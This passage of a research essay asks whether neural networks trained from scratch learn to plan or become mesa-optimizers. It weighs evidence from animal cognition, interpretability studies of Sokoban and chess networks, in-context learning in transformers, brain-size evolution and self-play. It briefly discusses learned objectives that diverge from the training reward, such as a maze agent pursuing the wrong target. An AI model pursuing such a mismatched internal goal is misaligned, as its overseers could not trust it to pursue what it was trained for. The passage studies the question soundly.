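The inference from animals to networks is stronger if planning evolved many times, because that would suggest that suitable conditions reliably produce it. Planning may have evolved fewer times than a long list of planning species suggests. Apes, monkeys and rats could all have inherited it from one early mammal, and ravens and jays, which belong to the same family of birds, could also have inherited it from a common ancestor.

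Shulman and Bostrom's argument about intelligence implies that the human case is weak evidence of how often planning evolves, so the number of times it evolved outside the human lineage is more informative. The table assumes that planning evolved at most once in each group.

| Animals that plan | Independent origins | Origins outside the human lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 0 |
| Humans and other mammals | 1 | 0 |
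| Mammals and birds | 2 | 1 |
| Mammals, birds and jumping spiders | 3 | 2 |

The dispute over ravens and jays matters more here than the one over apes, because birds may be the only vertebrates besides mammals that plan. If chained associations explain the birds' behavior, vertebrates may provide no case of planning that evolved independently of mammals. Jumping spiders might still provide one. Mugan and MacIver cite evidence that these spiders plan while stalking other spiders, and consider octopuses and their relatives possible planners too, though nobody had measured this in octopuses or their relatives when the two wrote.

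Osvath and Johansson argue that birds and mammals separately evolved the ability to simulate events, which helped them find the large amounts of food that a warm body needs. The two groups' last common ancestor lived about 325 million years ago and was cold-blooded. Both groups later became warm-blooded, gained far more neurons, and evolved brain regions with similar functions from different tissue.

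If planning did evolve separately in birds and mammals, the two origins were still not completely independent. Both groups inherited an early form of the hippocampus, a brain region that stores a map of the surroundings, from their fish ancestors. Each then had to evolve a way of using the map to compare possible actions, but not the map itself. This may have made planning much easier to evolve than it would be for a network to learn from random weights, because the network has to learn both the map and how to use it.

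## Trained networks that came to plan or optimize

At least one network, starting from random weights, has learned how its moves change its surroundings and how to use that knowledge to choose a route. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules, a simulator or a search procedure (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019).

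The network has three layers, each applying the same small filters at every square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, reusing the same weights, and carries its internal state over to the next move. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks, including some with planning built into their architecture. The table shows how many new levels each network solved after a billion steps of training.

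| Network | Built-in planning | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated three-layer network | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without recurrence | None | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Imagined sequences of moves | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN | Tree search | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Repeated calculation of each square's value | 56% |

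A high score doesn't show that a network plans. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behavior alone, and their most suggestive test forced a trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The extra computation raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve this way.

### Training on fewer levels

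Guez and colleagues also trained their networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They compared the network described above with a smaller one, which had a single layer that ran once per move. With 10,000 training levels, the smaller network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the larger network's was 6.5 points lower. The larger network had about 17% more parameters but did three times as much computation, so its advantage probably came mainly from the extra computation. Results were similar in Boxworld, a puzzle about finding keys in the right order.

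Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels than networks trained on 900,000 levels did, although they had more chances to memorize each one. If an episode lasts 50 steps, a billion steps of training is enough to play each of 1,000 levels 20,000 times, or each of 900,000 levels about 22 times. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection contains enough easy levels for the network to progress gradually to hard ones, and that a network can't memorize a solution it has never reached.

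In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, variety matters only because it makes search more useful. In Sokoban, variety also seems to have made good solutions easier to reach. But that would help any strategy that improves through small successes, including a large set of heuristics.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network forms plans by training their own copy and examining its activations. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto a given square later in the level, and from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square, and both did far better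 than probes given the board itself.

Connected across the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow during the first few moves. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers forced the network to wait five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate even though nothing on the board changed.

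A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the plans. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 where a box could. The network normally chose the short path. They then changed its activations to represent a plan that avoided the short path and started along the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, and the box did in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

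Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe of the network's represented plan correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The player also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its score by 0.1 points.

These detours appear to give the network time to plan. Most began in the first five steps of a level. When a detour began, the plan scored 51% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than it did outside the detours. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early detours. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks replaced much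 of their detouring with waiting, and the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

This is a direct example of training that penalizes computation without eliminating it. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a six-step pause loses 0.6, so pausing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The threshold is lower if a stuck player would otherwise keep losing points until time runs out. The detours tend to start when the plan is poor, so the penalty seems to have made extra planning selective, as the earlier calculation for reasoning tokens suggested it could.

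### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the algorithm in the weights. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means a box there will be pushed right. The paper identifies 59 channels that carry parts of a path. Erasing the values these channels retained from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

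The network starts short path segments at the boxes and targets. Small filters then extend each segment one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Other filters let a path turn. The extension filters encode where a box ends up after a push, so they contain part of a model of the game.

When a path reaches a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The same filters carry the negative value back along the path and erase the part that led to the wall, so that another route can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative value positive when a path was about to be erased. In the channels for distant moves, this stopped the erasure 85% of the time.

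If two routes for the same box survive, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

Bush and colleagues had compared the algorithm to bidirectional search, which searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet, and the weights support that comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

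The competition between routes appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. Reachability seems to have been less of an obstacle here than for the small transformers that had trouble learning graph search. One likely reason is that an incomplete version of the algorithm is already useful, since a filter that extends a path by one square can help with easy levels even if the network can't yet backtrack. The architecture also makes the filter easy to learn, because the network stores it once and applies it at every square and on every pass.

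### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

The 2025 paper concludes that the network does search, and calls it an example of an agentic mesa-optimizer. The 2024 paper had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. Its probes did not find a value stored for each plan, and extra thinking time did not help most on the levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions.

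The later evidence settles part of this disagreement by showing that the network holds competing routes at the same time, rejects some because of where they lead, and chooses among the rest. This counts as search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though the network doesn't list complete plans and compare their scores.

The case that the network represents an objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work like a value function, a measure of how good each action is. Targets produce positive activation, walls produce negative activation, and the network takes the route with the strongest activation. But the same activations also represent the route, so the network has no separate representation of success to check a plan against.

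The activations also fail to match the training reward in one respect. Every step loses points, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations don't record length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the route of length 13 over the route of length 7. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might pursue red things instead of doors, is a more serious example of the same kind of mismatch.

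Another result in the 2024 paper suggests the network represents routes more clearly than goals. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases, but editing which target it would fill next did so in only about 5%. The target probe was also less accurate, so it may have missed the relevant representation. On the present evidence, the network clearly plans, and it is a mesa-optimizer if a score built into the planning process counts as an explicitly represented objective.

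### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Researchers have also reported optimization in networks that predict sequences. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer can fit a small model to its context, using the same kind of update that trains networks. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

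In the simplest task, a fixed rule turned each item into the next, and every sequence had its own rule. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the items and Φ is a guess at the rule, the error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)²

Suppose the sequence begins 1, 2, 4. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, three steps of gradient descent give Φ = 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The corresponding predictions for the fourth item are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the correct answer of 8.

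A simplified attention layer can take the first of these steps. It multiplies the current item, 4, by each earlier item to measure their similarity, then uses the results to weight the items that followed:

0.1 × [(4 × 1) × 2 + (4 × 2) × 4] = 4

This is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind, its weights came very close to weights that carry out that step.

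Deeper networks learned a faster procedure, which also rescales the data so that each step makes more progress. Standard seven-layer transformers predicted about as well as seven steps of this procedure. Probes could read the correct next item more easily from the activations at each successive layer, as expected if the layers gradually improve an internal model. The trained transformers could also solve simple regression problems they had not been trained on.

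These networks optimize something, but it's unclear how well they fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent counts as search when it trains a network, so it should also count when it runs inside one. However, the single layer never calculates the error L(Φ). It computes a weighted sum, which an observer can describe either as one step of optimization or as a formula for making a prediction. The first description is more informative for deep networks, which improve their answer over several layers. But even deep networks only fit a model to data. They are not planners, because they don't choose among actions by considering the consequences.

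Whether a transformer learns to optimize also depends on its training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simple transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not learn ordinary gradient descent.

The claim is harder to extend to language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that much of the early evidence came from transformers trained directly on sets of worked examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The proposed constructions also need some weight matrices to be over 99.99% zeros, but the weights of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, are much less sparse.

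Their other objection is that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while a language model's answer can change when the examples in its prompt are rearranged. In-context learning therefore can't exactly match batch gradient descent. It could still be another form of optimization, since a procedure that learns from one example at a time can also depend on order. In direct comparisons on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's predictions in different ways.

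Von Oswald and colleagues' later experiments partly answer the first objection, because their transformers were trained to predict the next item, as language models are. But each training sequence followed one simple rule throughout, which text rarely does. The experiments show that next-item prediction can produce an optimizer when the best prediction comes from fitting a model, but they don't show that language models contain the same optimizer.

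### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

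They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each position slightly, in a way that changed the best move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then, while the network processed the original position, they copied in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. If a copied activation made the network's answer worse, it must have replaced information that the network needed.

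The square where the player's second move would end, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. For example, replacing the tenth-layer activations for that square lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. No other square had even a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues traced part of the route this information takes. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried it from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero could lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers.

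This is good evidence that the network considers a future move when choosing the present one, but the tests followed only the best line of play, so they don't show that it compares several futures. The puzzles were also chosen to make look-ahead likely, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

A later study, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether a network compares moves. It broke a newer Leela network's computation into simpler features and traced which ones affected each candidate move. Different moves had largely separate pathways that ran in parallel. Some features also tracked whether the position was very good or very bad for the player, so the network represents something like the likely result of the game.

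One of their examples shows the limits of this process. White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to a feature that exaggerated the need to defend against a threat. A procedure that reliably worked out the result of each candidate move would have found the checkmate, which took only one move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a related failure, in which learned preferences override the network's look-ahead.

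The chess network looks ahead and evaluates several moves, but there is less evidence than in Sokoban that it chooses a move by comparing predicted outcomes. It is also a less independent example, because networks in programs of this type are trained to predict the moves that the tree search favors. Its look-ahead may therefore be a compressed imitation of a search that people wrote, whereas the Sokoban network had no planner to imitate.

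The two networks also store their knowledge differently. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread across the chess network's layers. The Sokoban network reuses the same filters on every pass, so the argument from compression applies better to it.

### Planning in language models

A language model writing a rhyming poem may reach the last word of a line with no suitable rhyme available if it doesn't plan the ending before starting the line. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues as evidence that language models represent future words in tasks such as poetry. They also note that the study's explanations apply only to the particular prompts it examined.

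A model that represents a later word and writes toward it has a plan by the 2024 Sokoban paper's definition, which requires only a sequence of future actions. To show search, researchers would have to find several possible endings in the activations and show that the model chose among them by how well each would work. To show a mesa-objective, they would also have to find the criterion the model used to judge the endings. A good rhyme might be a sufficient criterion for one line, but finding that wouldn't establish a goal that guides the model in other tasks.

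Models that reason in text can do some of their planning where people can read it. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which learned to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. A model that writes down two approaches, works through both and keeps the better one is searching, whatever happens inside each forward pass. Its objective is harder to identify, because the model can write down the user's goal without revealing what training has led it to favor. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

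### Which conditions were present

| Case | Task diversity | Episode length | Memory or recurrence | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Up to 900,000 levels with the same rules | Up to 120 moves | Internal state lasts all level, and weights are reused on every pass | No charge within a move, but extra moves lose reward |
| Transformers that fit a model in context | A new rule in every sequence | One sequence | Attention to earlier items | No charge, but the number of layers sets a limit |
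| Chess network | A vast number of positions with the same rules | A game, with each move chosen in one forward pass | No repeated weights within a pass | No charge, but the number of layers sets a limit |
| Language model writing poetry | Very varied text | One context | Attention to earlier text, including the model's own | No charge within a pass, but the number of layers sets a limit |

Every case had varied tasks, but so did many networks that nobody has found to plan. In Sokoban, the recurrent network without a grid layout was trained on the same levels but solved far fewer of them, and extra computation time did not help it. Nobody has ruled out that this network plans, but its results suggest that the match between architecture and task can matter as much as the variety of tasks.

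Recurrence helps networks plan but isn't essential. The chess network looks ahead without it, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet. A penalty for computation doesn't prevent planning either, at least when it is small compared with the reward for success.

The table leaves out that Sokoban and chess both have a fully visible board and fixed rules, which let the network predict what its moves will do. The Sokoban network can also prepare before a push that it can't undo. These conditions describe the tasks more precisely than "varied" does, and they are close to those under which Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey benefited from planning.

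None of these experiments both varied task diversity and measured planning directly. Raventós and colleagues and Ku and colleagues varied the training tasks but tested learning, not planning. Guez and colleagues came closest with their three sets of Sokoban levels, but they measured success on new levels and did not look for plans inside each network. A network that solves fewer levels might lack a planner or have one that works badly.

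Researchers could now separate these possibilities by training the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, keeping the mixture of easy and hard levels constant, and looking for path channels in each trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues have already automated much of that last step to compare networks trained from different starting weights. If the channels were equally common and important in all three networks, the number of levels would not explain why the network learned to plan. If they appeared only in the networks trained on more levels, that would be the first direct support from Sokoban for the claim that varied tasks favor planning.

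## Ecological and social explanations of large brains

The Sokoban network learned to plan without ever dealing with another agent, but many biologists think animals evolved large brains largely because they have to deal with one another. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, an overview of research on the evolution of cognition, divides explanations of large brains into ecological and social ones. Ecological explanations mostly concern finding food, knowing when it will be available and getting at it. They include the idea, discussed earlier, that flexible animals cope better with lean seasons. Social explanations concern allies and rivals. According to the best known, the social brain hypothesis, keeping track of relationships is so demanding that animals with more complicated social lives need larger brains.

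If ecological or social explanations of large brains also explained planning, they would suggest what to vary in training. Under the ecological explanations, training one agent in many different environments should be enough to produce planning, while under the social ones, opponents, partners or people would matter more.

### Fruit, leaves and group size

In a 1992 study of primates, Robin Dunbar found that species living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet was unrelated to its relative size. Later findings were less consistent. As DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, one study found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another found them in species where both sexes have several mates. Researchers presented both results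 as support for the social brain hypothesis.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien et al., 2017) reexamined the question with more than 140 species. After accounting for body size and shared ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system explained the remaining differences. DeCasien gives two possible reasons. Fruit is patchy in space and time and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence. It also contains more energy than leaves, so it could support a larger brain even if foraging did not favor intelligence.

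Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested how much such results depend on researchers' choices. They took six common predictors of brain size in 40 primate species and ran all 63 possible combinations, with each predictor appearing in 32. The table shows how often three of the predictors had a statistically significant effect.

| Predictor | Effect on whole brain | Effect on neocortex |
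|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

So a researcher who measured whole brains would usually conclude that diet matters, and one who measured the neocortex would always conclude that group size does. Wartel and colleagues could also reverse both of DeCasien's main findings. The effect of fruit lost significance when they updated the data on diet and other predictors, and group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements. Body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in primate brain size, which leaves little variation for the hypotheses to explain. Wartel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify favoring any one hypothesis.

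Ecological and social explanations are hard to separate partly because the two kinds of demand are correlated. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that most social and ecological traits of primates can be reduced to a single dimension. If the species that search widely for food also tend to have complicated social lives, a small change in the data can alter which demand appears to explain brain size.

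In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) analyzed 128 species with a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt after its diet or social system changes. Species with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eating species smaller ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. They attribute the effect of diet to the energy needed to digest leaves, which limits brain size, rather than to the mental demands of finding fruit, which would favor larger brains.

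### Beyond primates

Evidence from carnivores weakens the claim that social life is generally the main cause of large brains. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primates with 85 carnivores. In primates, brain size was linked to both diet and sociality. In carnivores, it was linked to the size of an animal's range, and they found no support for the social brain hypothesis.

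The largest of these comparisons, *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022), covers 1,886 species. How a bird gets its food explained more of the variation in brain size than any other ecological or social factor. For their body size, birds that pick food off leaves or bark had brains about 7% larger than birds that fly out from a perch to catch prey in the air. Diet had no detectable effect, so Hardie and Cooney suggested that the advantage lay in motor skill.

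Social life had some effect in birds, but mostly not the predicted one. Species with weak, seasonal pair bonds had brains about 6% smaller than solitary species, and species with lasting bonds did not differ clearly from solitary ones. Species that defend a territory all year had brains about 4% larger than those that defend none, so rivals may matter more than partners. All of these effects are small, and the way a bird gets its food accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in relative brain size. When Hardie and Cooney analyzed 13 groups of birds separately, they found that different factors mattered in different groups and that no factor mattered in three of them.

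Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a harder case for the social brain hypothesis. They have some of the largest brains among invertebrates relative to body size, but most live short, solitary lives and die after breeding once, and many eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* covers 79 species. Those living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that gather in groups had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so the data are also compatible with a small positive effect.

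The study tested a prediction from a mathematical model in which an animal can evolve a large brain through trial-and-error learning alone, if what it learns brings in enough food to support the brain. The seafloor is more complicated and richer in food than open water, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It does show that a lineage can evolve a large brain without lasting social groups. Vertebrates and cephalopods last shared an ancestor over 500 million years ago, so cephalopods are a more independent case than another mammal would be.

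The best general evidence for the social explanation comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024). It combined 584 results from 103 studies and found a positive link between sociality and cognition across species, within species and during individual development. The link was similar whether studies measured brains or test performance. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports such a link within species of wild fish. However, most studies in the meta-analysis concerned primates, other mammals and birds, and a link with sociality doesn't rule out an equally strong link with foraging.

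### Which abilities go with which demands

Brain size is only a proxy for flexible behavior, so tests of specific abilities are more informative. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. Group living seems to have improved social skills without producing a general ability that also helps with nonsocial tasks.

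The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species, in which species with more varied diets showed better self-control, regardless of group size. The relationship may not hold within a species, because pheasants that did poorly on similar tests had broader diets.

The closest evidence on planning comes from *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024). They measured two regions at the front of the brain, the frontal pole and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in 16 primate species. Laboratory studies link the frontal pole to metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to working memory and planning. Daily travel distance, used as a measure of foraging demands, predicted the size of both regions. Population density,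 used as a measure of social demands, clearly predicted only the size of the frontal pole.

These results are only weak evidence that foraging favored planning while social life favored metacognition. On a common scale, the effect of population density was 0.38 for the frontal pole and 0.30 for the planning region, a small difference. Both regions also grow almost exactly in step with the whole brain. Once Bouret and colleagues accounted for whole-brain size, neither travel distance nor population density had a significant effect on either region. The study is therefore better evidence that wide-ranging primates have large brains than that foraging favored planning in particular.

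### A model of how human brains grew

Comparisons between species can't show what caused a change in a single lineage. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) instead simulated how brains might have grown in hominins (humans and their extinct relatives).

The simulated individuals are all female. Each has a limited supply of energy, which she divides among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her genes determine how much goes to the growth of each at every age. A kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary tissue. The brain acquires and stores skills, which help her obtain more energy. Her fertility is proportional to the number of egg-containing follicles that are ready to ovulate. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed.

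She gets energy by solving four kinds of problem: facing the environment alone, facing it with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. González-Forero varied the mixture of problems, how partners' skills combine, and how quickly the returns to learning diminish. A few skills are enough to get most of the available energy if returns diminish strongly, but further learning keeps increasing the energy she gets if they diminish weakly.

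| Condition | Effect on brain size in the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food alone | Larger brains | Skills bring in energy |
| Finding food alone, with weakly diminishing returns to learning | Brains can reach human size | Adults keep benefiting from a brain they grew in childhood |
| Cooperation | Smaller brains | An individual can rely on her partner's brain |
| Competition | Arms races, but no stable human-sized brain | The energy needed to keep up becomes too great |

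With suitable settings, the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and, less accurately, those of *Australopithecus afarensis*. The settings for modern humans include many more problems that individuals face alone, far fewer that partners face together, and weakly diminishing returns. Brains then grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. González-Forero suggests that culture might keep the returns from diminishing quickly, because skilled individuals can keep learning from the rest of the population. The model doesn't simulate culture, so this is an interpretation.

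The outcome also depends on where evolution starts. Under the settings for modern humans, one ancestral population evolved human-sized brains and another lost its brain. Large brains required ancestors that already developed large bodies under these settings, but when individuals faced only the environment, both large- and small-bodied ancestors led to large brains. This is another form of the reachability problem, since the same final conditions can reward a large brain without every lineage being able to evolve one.

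### Evolving and being favored

The most surprising claim about the model is that selection never acts directly on brain size. It acts directly only on follicles. Brains grow because mutations that increase brain growth also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. In simplified notation, the change in brain size B over evolutionary time τ is

dB/dτ = ι Σ Lⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the strength of selection on follicle number at age j, Lⱼ is how strongly brain size and follicle number at that age vary together, and ι depends on the supply of mutations. If every Lⱼ is zero, brain size doesn't evolve.

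Suppose mutations for a larger brain lower follicle number at age 15 by one unit, because the brain uses energy that would otherwise go to follicles, and raise it at age 30 by three units, because a skilled adult gets more food. Suppose also that selection is half as strong at 30 as at 15, because fewer individuals live that long. The net effect is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so larger brains evolve. In the simulation, the correlation was likewise negative for early follicles and positive for late ones.

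González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe the human brain in this model as a by-product of selection for fertility, which makes it sound more accidental than it is. Fitness in the model depends only on follicle number and a fixed survival rate, so direct selection could not act on brain size or any other trait except follicle number. González-Forero also calculated "total selection", which includes a trait's effects on fitness through development. At the start of the human simulation, total selection favored larger brains at every age because they brought in the energy that fertility required.

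The same distinction applies to a network trained by backpropagation. The loss depends directly only on the network's outputs, so training can favor a search in the middle layers only through the search's effect on those outputs, which is the kind of effect that total selection measures. Search would therefore be "not selected for" in González-Forero's sense in every trained network, and this would not make search any less likely.

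The model does weaken, in a more practical way, the inference that a trait that evolved was itself favored by selection. In all the hominin scenarios, direct selection favors more follicles. The scenarios produce different brains because they change how energy, skills and growth affect one another during development. For a network, this means that the objective and the range of tasks don't fully determine what training will produce. The architecture and the starting weights can change which internal mechanisms are correlated with a better score.

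González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also point out that the causation behind a correlation across species can be the reverse of what is assumed. Larger brains may have made larger groups possible, and may have let some birds move into seasonal regions. A similar problem arises in AI development, because developers can give long and varied tasks to models that are already capable. If the models trained on the most varied tasks planned the most, the variety might be a result of their ability as well as a cause of it.

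González-Forero states that the simulation shows why human-sized brains could have evolved, not why they did. The simulation assumes asexual reproduction and very small mutations, and its simulated children grow more slowly than real ones. Models that assume different causes might match the same fossils.

### What would correspond in training

| Problem for an animal | Counterpart in training | What it adds |
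|---|---|---|
| Finding food in a varied habitat | One agent in many different worlds | Problems that don't react to the agent's progress |
| Outwitting rivals | Competitive self-play | Opponents that improve along with the agent |
| Working with partners | A team with a shared reward | Others who can do part of the work |
| Learning from accumulated knowledge | Predicting human text | A supply of skills that no one individual could discover |

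González-Forero's individual results don't transfer directly to trained networks. In the model, arms races fail to produce large brains because such brains use too much energy. A network of fixed size has no such limit unless training penalizes computation. Cooperation lowers brain size in the model because one individual can save energy by depending on another's brain. When every member of a team runs the same weights, a weaker network weakens the whole team. Free riding is still possible if the agents have separate weights, or if one copy waits for another to finish the job.

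Human text is the closest equivalent in training to the culture that González-Forero suggests, and a model can keep learning from it long after learning grammar. But each simulated hominin starts life without skills, while a model can store what it learns from text in its weights. This reduces the need to learn in context, as in the earlier biology textbook example.

Self-play has the clearest theoretical advantage over a fixed set of tasks. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) distinguish problems of fixed size from problems that grow because a lineage responds to them. They argue that a problem of fixed size can't explain why a trait keeps changing in one direction for two million years, and they list social competition as one candidate for a growing problem. Similarly, an agent that solves 99% of a fixed set of puzzles has almost nothing left to gain from them.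 In self-play, two equally good players each win about half their games at any skill level, so either can still gain by improving.

A player can improve without getting better at planning, by memorizing more responses, becoming harder to predict, or exploiting a weakness in the current opponent.

### What opponents have produced

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes the classic experiment, in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, though the rules stayed the same.

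The agents played hundreds of millions of games, so they could have learned to lock up a ramp in advance as a habit that had led to winning, even though it looks like foresight. To measure what the agents had gained, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five simple tests of memory and building. On three of the tests, they did modestly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents that had explored the same kind of world alone, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They had no advantage on the other two. In this direct comparison, training against opponents transferred only slightly better than solitary exploration.

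Language models start with far more knowledge, so self-play may work differently for them. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play simple games against itself. Training on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, improved its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning more than imitating 25,000 expert games did. Playing against a fixed opponent worked less well, as expected if the model soon learns all it can from such an opponent.

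Kuhn poker is so small that a table of 12 entries can specify a complete strategy for both players, so it can't have required much search. The model seems to have transferred a way of reasoning in text, such as dividing a problem into cases or weighing outcomes by their probability. The pretrained model could already do this to some extent, and the game rewarded it for doing so more reliably.

Transfer to mathematics may also be a misleading measure. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an older model from the same Qwen family with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a standard set of math problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families showed little of this effect. For some models, then, a rise in math scores may come partly from abilities that pretraining left unused, and not entirely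 from the opponent.

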